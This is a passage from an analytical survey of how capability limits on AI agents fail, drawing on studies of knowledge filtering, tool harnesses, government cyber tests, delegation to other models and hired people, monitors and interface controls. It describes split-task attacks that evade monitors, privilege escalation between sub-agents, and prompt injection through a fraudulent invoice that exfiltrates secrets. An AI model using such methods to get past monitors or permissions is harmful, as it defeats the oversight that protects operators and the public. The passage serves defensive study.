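Researchers can test a limited AI model much as Kirschner and colleagues tested robot arms, by keeping the machine the same, changing the attachment and measuring again. For a model, the attachment might be a page of text, a program that solves puzzles or a better harness. If the score rises, the limit on the model did not cap what the model and attachment could do together.

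### Supplying missing knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues could make an unusually clean comparison because they controlled all the text their models were trained on. They trained several models of the same design, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each model was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model was trained on unfiltered text. The strictest filter, which used only the list of biology keywords, removed about 8 percent of the documents for the main phase of training.

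The filtered models' lack of knowledge was hard to measure because a model can score 46 percent on the usual test of dual-use biology by always picking the longest answer. The test has four choices per question, so blind guessing should score 25 percent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version that never shows the choices side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

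The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on the kind of text that had been filtered out. The models withstood 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens, which is more than ten times as much as the best methods for suppressing knowledge in a finished model could withstand. Circuit breaking, one of those methods, soon stopped working even when the further training used harmless Wikipedia articles.

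The whole attack of ten thousand steps took only about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be harder to get than the computing time. They already had 24,453 suitable documents, which were part of a package of data and tests that had cost its makers more than $200,000.

Giving the models the information to read required no training. O'Brien and colleagues had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be answerable by an expert, hard for a non-expert, and trivial for anyone with the abstract. When given the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one performed well.

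This comparison isolates the effect of missing knowledge, because the abstract gives the model a fact without changing its skills. It is also the most favourable case for the tool, because someone had already found the right abstract, the question needed only that one source, and none of the models ran as an agent.

Circuit breaking did better here than filtering. Models trained with it often failed to answer even when given the abstract. Combining the two methods therefore covers more attacks than either does alone, but no defence stopped an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the abstract. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do both. The combination is more useful for models on a developer's own servers, where outsiders can supply text but usually can't retrain the model as they like.

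### Finer filters and removal after training

A filter that judges whole documents lets through stray sentences on the forbidden subject. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from the occasional French phrase in its English training text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) mention this as a reason to filter individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In the strictest version, they replaced every medical token with a blank.

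The largest of these models predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Filtering whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of about 30. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored around chance, while their knowledge of general biology fell only slightly.

Over the range of sizes tested, both kinds of filter had more effect on larger, more capable models. This is mildly reassuring about Bostrom's worry that a clever system would work out the missing facts from hints. But a model with 1.8 billion parameters is tiny by current standards, and predicting medical text is very different from the kind of deduction Bostrom had in mind.

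Rathi and Radford also tested an unlearning method called RMU, which retrains a finished model so that its internal activity on the unwanted subject turns into noise. They measured how much medical text each model needed to reach the level of an unfiltered one. At the largest size, the model with blanked-out tokens needed 13 times as much text as the RMU model, but the model trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as much.

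That second figure is far below the tenfold advantage O'Brien and colleagues found for filtering documents. The two teams tested different removal methods and judged recovery differently. Model size may also matter, because RMU's disadvantage grew with size and O'Brien's models were almost four times as large. Both teams found that it is harder to give a model knowledge it never learned than to restore knowledge somebody tried to remove, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

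A filtered model can still learn to refuse. After the same refusal training, the models with blanked-out tokens declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not decline noticeably more questions on other subjects. Such refusals could be useful in an agent with a search tool, though they would still be only a behavioural safeguard.

### Supplying a missing skill

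A passage of text can supply a fact, but it is less help to a model that can't do a long calculation without making a mistake. Guo, Wu and Yiu studied this weakness in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), using puzzles in which a model must put a row of up to 16 items into a given order by swapping neighbours. The model has to keep track of the whole row, and one mistake usually spoils the result. An ordinary program solves such a puzzle in under a tenth of a second by trying every order reachable in one swap, then in two, and so on.

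Guo and colleagues tested twelve models on the puzzles, first without the program and then with it. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, the models solved 17 to 42 percent without the program and 76 to 94 percent with it. The table shows results for five of the models, along with a condition in which the researchers told the model how many swaps the shortest solution needed.

| Model | Alone (%) | Told the number of swaps (%) | With the program (%) |
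|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 17.2 | 20.8 | 76.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.6 | 29.8 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4o | 28.3 | 34.2 | 89.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.8 | 41.3 | 93.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.7 | 45.9 | 93.1 |

To explain the failures, Guo and colleagues assume that the chance of a slip rises as the work goes on. Let the chance of a slip at step $i$, given that everything before it was right, be $\epsilon_0 + ci$. The chance of getting that step right is $1 - \epsilon_0 - ci$, which is never more than $e^{-(\epsilon_0 + ci)}$. Multiplying over $m$ steps gives

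$$P(\text{no slip in } m \text{ steps}) \le \exp\left(-\epsilon_0 m - \frac{c\,m(m+1)}{2}\right)$$

For GPT-4o, the researchers set $\epsilon_0$ at 0.02 and $c$ at 0.001, which means the chance of an error starts at 2 percent and rises by a tenth of a percentage point with each step. The formula then gives a 77 percent chance of success for 10 steps, 50 percent for 22 and 34 percent for 30. GPT-4o solved 78 percent of puzzles at 10 swaps and 34 percent at 30. The match is weak evidence for the explanation, because the researchers chose the constants to fit these results. But the formula does show how a small error rate at each step makes a long task likely to fail. By the same formula, a user who wants the model to be right 95 percent of the time can trust it with only about two swaps.

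With the program, GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 94 percent on the shortest puzzles to 82 percent on the longest. The model now has to state the puzzle correctly and copy out the answer, and neither task gets much harder as the number of swaps grows. The remaining failures were formatting, reading and copying errors in the exchange between the model and the program.

The models failed at least partly because they lacked the skill. Urging them to reason at greater length added about one percentage point to their scores, as did training one small model on 5,000 worked solutions. Training might have helped more with a larger model or more examples, but the program raised every model's score by more than 50 points.

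Qwen-2.5-7B, the weakest of the twelve, did far better with the program than the best model did without it. Capping a model at Qwen's level would not have stopped it from solving long puzzles once somebody attached a few lines of ordinary code. The model's ability still mattered, since with the program Qwen failed on 24 percent of the puzzles and the best model failed on 6 percent.

Few real jobs come with a program that does the hard part perfectly, so Guo and colleagues treat the gain as an upper limit on what handing work to a tool can achieve. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones can probably manage more swaps unaided. A tool is most likely to get around an intrinsic cap when a programmer can specify the missing skill exactly.

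### Supplying a better harness

A harness can also help by, for example, splitting a question into parts or rejecting a badly formatted answer. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked strong models to write harnesses for weaker ones without changing the weaker models' parameters. The weaker models had to answer questions about what the people in a story know, believe and want, such as where a woman will look for her keys if somebody moved them while she was out. Each strong model could study and practise on 195 sample questions with answers. The researchers then ran its harness on the full set of 3,900 questions.

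The table gives average scores over harnesses from five strong models, where 1 would be perfect.

| Type of question | GPT-5.4-mini alone | With harness | Gemini-3.5-flash alone | With harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether someone saw a change (BigToM) | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Beliefs about beliefs (Hi-ToM) | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Goals inferred from actions (MMToM-QA) | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
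| Several people's goals and beliefs (MuMA-ToM) | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.488 | 0.750 | 0.761 | 0.871 |

The best harness in this comparison raised GPT-5.4-mini's score to 0.912. GPT-5.4, the larger model in the same family, scored 0.619 without a harness, so a good harness helped more here than a better model. With a harness designed by people, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.939 and Gemini-3.5-flash scored 0.941, and the large difference between the two models shrank to 0.002.

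Part of this gain came from the tool, as with the swapping puzzles, and had little to do with the weaker model. The strong models noticed that many questions followed a pattern and wrote ordinary code to answer them. In one harness that scored 0.879, code answered practically every question and GPT-5.4-mini had almost nothing to do. Among the runs whose answers Qian and colleagues could trace, harnesses that left more to code generally scored higher. Such code is narrow, and a harness built around the patterns in one set of stories may be useless for a real conversation.

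The harness also seems to have brought out abilities that the models already had. The BigToM questions offer two choices, so Gemini-3.5-flash's score of 0.49 is no better than chance. The same model scored 0.98 on questions about several people's goals, so it probably could tell whether somebody had seen a change but didn't show this ability with the plain prompt. Qian and colleagues reach a similar view because, overall, harnesses helped most where a model had the most room to improve. A developer who tests a model with a plain prompt may therefore record a limit that the model doesn't have.

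A model doesn't always need a stronger helper. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote harnesses for itself, its average rose from 0.488 to 0.681, a gain roughly 70 percent as large as the average over all the runs. An agent that can write and run code may be able to provide some of its own help in the same way.

Gemini-3.5-flash scored lower with a harness than without one in 9 of the 20 combinations of builder and test, mostly where it was already doing well. Extra instructions and rules can make a model get questions wrong that it would otherwise have got right. These failures do little to make a cap more reliable, because users can discard a bad harness and keep a good one. The relevant figure for safety is therefore the highest score that any available harness can produce.

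### Changing the model and keeping the task

On the story questions, the right harness eliminated the difference between two models. A computer intrusion test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, had the opposite result. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how three OpenAI models performed against one simulated company network. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed.

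The institute spent five months building the network with a security firm, SpecterOps, and deliberately left no way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 out of 11 finished runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 out of 12. The median success took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

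The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so these figures don't describe what the public versions would do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. Because of that error, it is uncertain whether either GPT-6 model could have broken in from the intended starting point. The error affects the comparison between models less, provided GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, which is likely if the institute used the same network for all three.

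GPT-5.6 Sol's weakness thus worked as a limit, although nobody had designed it as one. A simple program had supplied the missing ability for the swapping puzzles, but none could do so here because the network had no known solution for a programmer to write down. The models had to form ideas about the network and test them. An intrinsic cap on that kind of open-ended skill is harder to get around with ordinary tools, though a stronger model could still supply the skill.

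According to Constantin, the two GPT-6 models also built or repaired their own tools, something the institute had not seen before in its test networks. This complicates the formula for effective power, $E = f(M, T, P)$, which lists the model's ability $M$ and its tools $T$ separately. If a model can write software and has somewhere to run it, its tools depend partly on its ability, and an operator's list of tools describes only what the agent starts with.

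Shorter tests showed much smaller differences between the models. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 percent on individual exercises in simulated network attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94 percent. In finding and exploiting software flaws, they averaged 100 and 85 percent. On evading detection, they scored 52 and 51 percent.

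Differences of this size can determine whether a model finishes a long job. If a model had a 94 percent chance of completing each of 20 consecutive steps, it would complete the whole job only 29 percent of the time. At 85 percent per step, that falls to 4 percent. These figures don't apply directly to the institute's network, where a model can retry a failed step and the steps differ in difficulty. But they do suggest that a developer can't use a model's scores on short exercises to judge how close it is to completing a long task.

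### How long a failure remains informative

GPT-5.6 Sol failed to break into the network with the harness, budget and number of attempts that the institute gave it, but this doesn't prove that it can't break into a network like this one. GPT-5.4-mini looked incapable of answering the story questions until somebody wrote it a better harness, and a better harness could change this result too. O'Brien and colleagues similarly concede that their attacks on filtered models, however carefully tuned, give only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could get out of a model.

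Small numbers of attempts add to the uncertainty. If a model succeeds once in a hundred tries on average, a tester who stops at ten has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no successes. Someone who runs a thousand copies of the same model is almost certain to see at least one.

Results against well-defended systems have also gone out of date quickly. Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The same model then got through the institute's network, which followed many of the recommended defensive practices, in every run it finished. The two organisations may mean different things by "hardened", and the head start may explain part of the difference. Even so, treating the earlier result as a limit on the model would have been overconfident.

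The institute's own forecasts have fared no better. It estimates how long a security task leading models can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it thought this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have since exceeded the projections. The February estimate also assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, which a user with more money can raise.

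The AI Security Institute's test networks are also easier than many real ones in some respects. The institute acknowledges in its report on trends in AI that they have lacked active defenders and any penalty for setting off alarms. Success on these networks may therefore overstate what a model could do against a well-guarded company. A model that fails on them may still be capable of more with better tools.

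Robot installers face a milder version of this problem, which DGUV handles by requiring new force measurements after a refit. A factory knows when it has fitted a new gripper, but a company that runs an agent may not notice when its search engine indexes a new paper or a supplier adds a function to a tool the agent already uses.

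## Experiments on delegation to other models, copies and people

An intrinsic cap limits only one model, but an agent can delegate work to other models or to people. Another model can supply almost any missing skill, and a person can also sign for a parcel or walk into a building. Force-limited robots offer no parallel, because a force-limited arm can't delegate a job to the welding robot in the next cell. When an agent can delegate, an intrinsic cap limits the whole system only if everything the agent can delegate to also lacks the ability.

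### Different models

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, paired a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that usually complies. In one test, each pair had to write a program that performed a specified function and also contained a particular security flaw. The capable model received only the harmless part of the work, and the weaker model did the rest. The researchers used 300 such tasks and also gave them to each model alone, both as a single request and in steps.

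| Model | Alone, single request (%) | Alone, in steps (%) | With Claude 3 Opus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0 | 3.3 | 42.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3 | 17.0 | 49.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3 | 16.3 | 31.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Splitting the task helped Llama 2 70B little until a second model, Claude 3 Opus, added the capability it lacked. Claude 3 Opus never wrote a flawed program, so its refusals worked as intended, but the pair still succeeded.

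A behavioural safeguard held Opus back, while Llama 2 70B mostly lacked the skill. That lack worked like an intrinsic cap, but a harmless program from another model was enough to get Llama 2 70B past it. Such a program wasn't enough for Llama 2 13B, which could seldom do even its own part. Mixtral's gain of six points could be partly chance. If Opus had been unable to program, the pairs would have done roughly as well as the weaker models did alone, but few people would want a version of Opus that couldn't program.

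Jones and colleagues also tested 130 hacking scripts, and help from Opus raised Mixtral's success rate from 10.8 to 21.5 percent. GPT-4 graded the programs and scripts, and some of the researchers struggled to judge correctness without help from a model, so the exact rates are uncertain. But grading errors are unlikely to explain a jump from 3 to 43 percent.

Those models are now old, and the researchers fixed in advance which model did which step. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) had a weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, direct sub-agents running the stronger GPT-5.2. No sub-agent saw the whole task. gpt-oss-120b solved none of a set of hard computer security exercises on its own, but it solved 37 to 40 percent when it directed the sub-agents. A developer who tested gpt-oss-120b alone would have recorded a capability limit that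 no longer held once it could direct a stronger model.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) provides a larger set of split tasks for testing agents. It contains 253 harmful tasks, each divided into three to nine steps. The paper used three safety classifiers to check whether each step looked harmless on its own.

### Copies of the same model

Copies bring no new skill, but together they can still achieve more than a single agent can. Zhan, Song and colleagues (*Agensh*, 2026) had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol rebuild large programs from scratch in six hours without internet access. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, 2026) asked groups to find contradictions planted in software manuals. Kim, Gu and colleagues (*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, 2025) compared single agents with small teams that had the same total computing budget.

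| Study | Task | One agent (%) | Group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | Rebuilding five programs | 19.3 | 28.8 (128 agents) |
| Zhan and colleagues | Rebuilding pandoc, a document converter | 33.9 | 55.1 (1,024 agents) |
| Qi and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 | Finding contradictions | 10.6 | 57.5 (8 agents) |
| Qi and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B | Finding contradictions, easier version | 4.1 | 50.9 (128 agents) |
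| Kim and colleagues | Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 (small team) |
| Kim and colleagues | Step-by-step planning | 56.8 | 17.0 (small team) |

Extra agents help most when the parts of a job can proceed separately. In financial analysis, one agent can read company filings while another reads the news. In the planning tasks, each step depended on the one before, and the teams used their budget on needless subtasks and messages. Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to lower the score once a single agent could do about 45 percent of a task.

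Zhan and colleagues did not give the large groups a fixed budget to share. With 128 agents, they used 128 times as many agent-hours and raised the average score by about half. On pandoc, going from 128 to 1,024 agents added only four points.

Adding agents can also make results worse. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) tested contradictory changes to the same program. A single agent that saw all the requirements succeeded 98 percent of the time, while agents that worked in parallel and saw only their own requirements succeeded 38 percent of the time. In *CooperBench* (2026), two coding agents did worse together than one did alone, and success fell further as the group grew from two to four. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) found that teams did worse in customer service too. In *Scaling Behavior of Single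 LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy with the older Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models rose and then fell as the number of agents increased from one to eight.

Relying on such failures as a limit would be risky, because better coordination software can remove them. On the easier contradiction task, two other ways of organising the same model never passed 7 percent, however many agents were used. Qi and colleagues reached 50.9 percent by giving the agents a searchable store of one another's findings that ranked the most-cited entries higher.

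Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, found another way past the plateau, which was to run several separate teams and keep only the best result. On all four tasks where they tried very large teams, a team of 100 agents scored lower than a team of 64. Ten teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8 to 30 percent.

The reason is partly statistical. If scores follow a bell curve with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected best of $N$ separate tries is

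$$V = \mu + \sigma a_N$$

where $a_N$ is 0 for one try, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. On one machine-learning task, a lone agent averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 81.7. A team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, and the best of ten teams should score about 92.1. A single team of 100 gets one try and can expect only its average. The measured advantage of ten teams over 100 lone agents was 17 percent, a little more than the 13 percent this predicts.

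These results count against limits that apply to each agent separately. On the same task, Wang and colleagues found that doubling an agent's working time from six hours to twelve raised its average by less than a point. Two agents working together for six hours cost the same as one working for twelve, but raised the average by 5.4 points. A rule that stopped every agent after six hours would therefore achieve little if an agent could start a second one.

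A cap on model size is also weaker than it looks. At the same cost, teams built from a 27-billion-parameter model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on four of eight tasks. This method needs a program that can score every attempt. Many jobs lack one, but a break-in has an obvious test of success.

A group of agents may keep working even when individual agents are stopped. Qi and colleagues made each agent miss four of every five steps on average. Eight agents still solved 22 percent of a set of theorem-proving problems, against 2 percent for one agent under the same conditions. The group did better because each agent's findings stayed in a shared store.

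Developers already run far larger groups than most of these. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that a group of around ten thousand agents produced OpenAI's proof on the famous Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Nobody tried the problem with a single agent, so we can't tell how much the size of the group contributed.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, give a theoretical reason why tests on small groups can mislead. They model agents that break into computers and start more agents there. Let $\mu$ now be the share of agents lost in each round, $p(N)$ the chance that $N$ cooperating agents succeed, and $\kappa$ the number of agents that a success adds for each existing one. The population grows if

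$$\kappa\, p(N) > \mu$$

Suppose a group loses one agent in ten each round, and a success adds one agent for every two in the group. The group grows only if its chance of success is above 20 percent. Ten agents that succeed 15 percent of the time would shrink in number, while a hundred that succeed 30 percent of the time would grow, although no single agent has become more capable. Crawley and Tanaka assume that a large group is no easier to detect than a small one, which may be too pessimistic. They recommend testing progressively larger groups in controlled conditions, which is sensible even if the model is only roughly right.

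### Sub-agents with other permissions

Delegation can also let an agent use permissions it doesn't have. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) observes that agents by default have full access to all their tools and data, even when an attacker may be controlling them. An agent with few permissions may therefore be able to use those of a more privileged agent by sending it a message. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) presents case studies of this kind, including systems in which an attacker has supplied one of the agents.

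The handover can also make a stranger's text look more trustworthy. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) shows that when a main agent passes on text from a tool, a sub-agent may receive it as if it were a user's instruction. The sub-agent has the same permissions as before, but it is more likely to use them on the stranger's behalf.

One remedy is a rule that a sub-agent may use only permissions that it shares with the agent that sent the job:

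$$P_{\text{job}} = P_{\text{sender}} \cap P_{\text{sub-agent}}$$

An agent that can only read invoices could then never trigger a payment through a finance sub-agent. If every handover follows the rule, permissions can only shrink along the chain. Software outside the models has to enforce the rule, because the finance sub-agent's own key would still work at the bank. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* proposes mandatory access control, in which a central policy, which the agents can't change, sets what each agent may do.

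The rule follows from simple set arithmetic, but it may block useful work. A company sets up a finance sub-agent because its other agents can't make payments. To keep that arrangement, the operator has to give the sender a narrow permission, such as requesting payments of up to £50 to known suppliers. The rule also doesn't limit skill, since a sub-agent with no permissions can still write a program for a model that can't write it itself.

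### People

A person can do physical work for an agent, appear in person on its behalf and supply a legal identity. RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets agents hire people through an ordinary software connection and holds the payment until the job is done. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, reports that jobs listed there include taking a photograph, attending a meeting and tasting a food product. The paper argues that an agent could commit physical crimes through the people it hires.

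*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), a study of the same marketplace, reports that the marketplace claimed 539,000 registered workers within two weeks. That figure doesn't show how many jobs agents gave them. The study compares the service to companies that pay people to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep programs out. Those companies supplied people to read images that software couldn't, and the new marketplaces supply people to run errands for agents.

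A model without a body can't attend a meeting, so no experiment is needed to show that hiring people extends an agent's reach. It is much less clear how often those workers would notice a harmful purpose and refuse. Someone hired to photograph a building, for example, may have no reason to ask why.

An agent might also persuade people to help without paying them. Jones and colleagues tested a loosely related task by having models write tweets to turn particular users against a politician. A pair of models did better than either model alone. However, GPT-4 played the users, whose histories came from accounts in a Russian disinformation operation, so the test is weak evidence about persuading real people. Lowering someone's opinion of a politician is also very different from persuading them to help an agent.

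### Traces, accounts and money

However, delegation usually requires an account, a key or a payment, so someone outside the model has a chance to refuse. An AI company can close an account, a marketplace can check who is hiring, and a bank can stop payments at a set limit, all without knowing which model thought of the plan.

Brown and colleagues tested whether an AI company can use the traces to detect attacks. An ordinary monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught their split attacks only about a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack. Their own monitor groups similar requests from different accounts and has a model review suspicious groups. Investigators had pieced together a 2025 espionage campaign from separate sessions in much the same way, but only afterwards.

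With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8 percent of the attacks and wrongly refused 1.47 percent of the harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 55 percent at the same rate of wrongful refusals, so the gain is modest. At that rate, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly refuse nearly 15,000 of them. Brown and colleagues say their monitor doesn't solve the problem.

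Monitors do worse when the attacker splits a task across accounts that the company can't connect. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, tested this with 91 harmful tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of work. Monitors were allowed to refuse at most 1 percent of those harmless requests and 0.5 percent of unrelated ones. Within these limits, attackers succeeded at least 99 percent of the time on kinds of task that were new to the monitors, and always succeeded if they could try twice. When harmless requests for the same pieces were rare, one monitor held attackers to about 40 percent success on the first try, but they reached 84 percent by the fifth.

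Better reading of the requests wouldn't have solved this. Sun and colleagues also tried a monitor with a perfect record of which pieces it had released to anyone. It stopped every attack, but only by refusing 22 percent of the harmless requests for those pieces. A monitor that knew which answers would end up with the same person stopped every attack without refusing anyone else. This strongly supports identity checks, although the researchers gave the monitor that information directly. They recommend reliably linking accounts, requiring payment and limiting request rates, but they didn't test how well these measures would work or what an attacker would pay to get round them.

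Identity checks also apply only at the companies involved. The weaker language models in the 2024 pairs were open-weight, so an attacker could run one on their own computer without an account. The capable model's provider would then see only the harmless part of the work.

The evidence supports limits on computing bills less than limits on payments. Wang and colleagues found that a team of ten small-model agents costs about as much as one or two GPT-5.6 Sol agents. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful break-in at the AI Security Institute cost $168, an amount many companies would spend on ordinary agent work without noticing. A computing budget low enough to prevent such an attack would also prevent a lot of useful work.

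A cap on payments should work better when an agent hires people, because an account limited to £500 can't pay a worker who wants £5,000. None of these studies tested such a cap on agents that hire people, and it wouldn't stop someone whom an agent had persuaded to help for free.

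## Tests of limits enforced where an agent calls its tools

An interface limit can stop a harmful tool call whichever model, copy or sub-agent made it. Engineers have built most of these limits to defend against indirect prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in an email, web page or document that an agent will read. The model may well follow those instructions, so the limits have to work even when it does.

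### One invoice and five checks

Suppose a company asks an agent to pay invoice 318 from a lamp supplier, for goods that cost £420. Before the invoice arrived, a fraudster raised the price to £480, changed the bank account to number 7731, and added a request to email back a list of the company's customers. The model takes the whole invoice as genuine.

The first limit is the company's list of permitted tools, which lets the agent read invoices, look up suppliers and make payments. The agent has no email tool, so it can't send the customer list. It can still pay a false price or pay into a false account, because the job requires the payment tool.

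The model then writes

`make_payment(invoice=318, account=7731, amount=480)`

and an argument check compares these values with the company's rules. One rule accepts only accounts in the company's own supplier register, so the software rejects the call and the model tries again with the registered account. Another rule allows any payment up to £500, which lets the false price through. Catching it would take a rule that compares the amount with the original order, and somebody would have to think of that in advance. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a more general remedy called ToolFence, which checks where a sensitive value came from. The company could then accept amounts from its order records and refuse amounts from an invoice.

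The payment also needs a credential. If the agent holds a permanent key, anyone who steals it can use it later. Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, replace the key with an approval for one exact request. Their software computes a code from the recipient, the caller and the other details. A separate program, the only one that can reach the outside service, recomputes the code before acting. It refuses if any detail has changed, or if the approval is too old or already used. For the lamp invoice, this would prevent a second payment under the same approval, but the approval would also cover the false price. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes a related design in which a short-lived certificate, made from the user's request, also limits which tools the agent can use. An agent asked only to summarise invoices would then have no payment tool.

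Budgets limit how much an agent can repeat an action. If the bank is slow to confirm the payment, the agent may keep requesting new approvals and paying again. A budget of one payment per invoice stops the second payment, and a budget of £1,000 a day stops the third. Neither budget stops the first payment, so the company still overpays its real supplier by £60.

These checks work only if the agent can't bypass them. In Brooker's design, the agent runs in an isolated environment whose only opening is a gateway, and network controls stop it from sending data anywhere else. A bank password left in a file would be of little use to an agent that can't contact the bank directly. But isolation doesn't protect against what the agent sends through the gateway.

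Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested such limits on a coding agent that sometimes had to upload a status report. When they cut off its network access, none of their attacks did harm, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in one set and 12 of 24 in another. They then let a program outside the isolated environment send requests to an approved address. The reports arrived, along with secrets that planted instructions had told the agent to include.

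Checking the contents of messages helped only partly. Singh and Srinivasa blocked any message that contained a full line from a file of secrets, but two attacks got past by sending the secret value without the label in front of it. A stricter check accepted only a report with exactly the expected text. In a small follow-up, it stopped both attacks but also rejected both harmless reports that were formatted differently. It accepted those reports once it was changed to ignore formatting differences. The tests used one small model and very few runs, so they show that such failures happen but give little evidence of how often.

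### Rules for each call and plans made in advance

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks with planted attacks. They report how often the attacks succeed and how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks every call against written rules about tools and their arguments. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the jobs listed in an email from Alice. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's workplace chat, so a model proposes rules that allow reading messages and posting there. One of the messages contains an attacker's request to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the software blocks the call.

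Progent also controls changes to the rules. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, determines whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones did not. Changes that only narrow what the agent may do take effect at once, but any that widen it need approval.

On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. Singh and Srinivasa quote a fall in the share of ordinary tasks completed, from 79.4 to 76.3 percent. The 1.0 percent figure doesn't test the approval step, because Shi and colleagues set the system to accept every widening of the agent's permissions automatically, to imitate a careless user. The figure depended partly on the planted text not misleading GPT-4o, the model that wrote the rules. When a person reviewed the rules and each widening, no attack succeeded.

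*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) independently repeated the test with a much smaller model. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 percent, and an attack designed specifically against Progent did no better, at 2.6 percent. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one such attack. The paper notes that other researchers had broken twelve earlier defences by designing attacks against each one, although most had shown near-zero attack success rates in their original tests. Those defences relied on the model or on detecting suspicious text, which makes them easier to attack than a fixed rule.

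CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) makes the agent's plan before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. *CaMeLoT* (2026) and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extend the design and explain how it works. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program. To pay the lamp invoice, the program might read it, extract the amount, look up the supplier's account and send the payment. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the amount. The planted request for the customer list can't add a step because the program is already written.

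The false price can still enter the program as a value. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it, and checks the labels before each tool call. A rule could block payment of any amount that came only from an invoice. According to Narisetty and colleagues, no attack of the kind CaMeL covers succeeded on AgentDojo. With CaMeL, the agent completed 77 percent of tasks, compared with 84 percent without it, and used about 2.8 times as much text.

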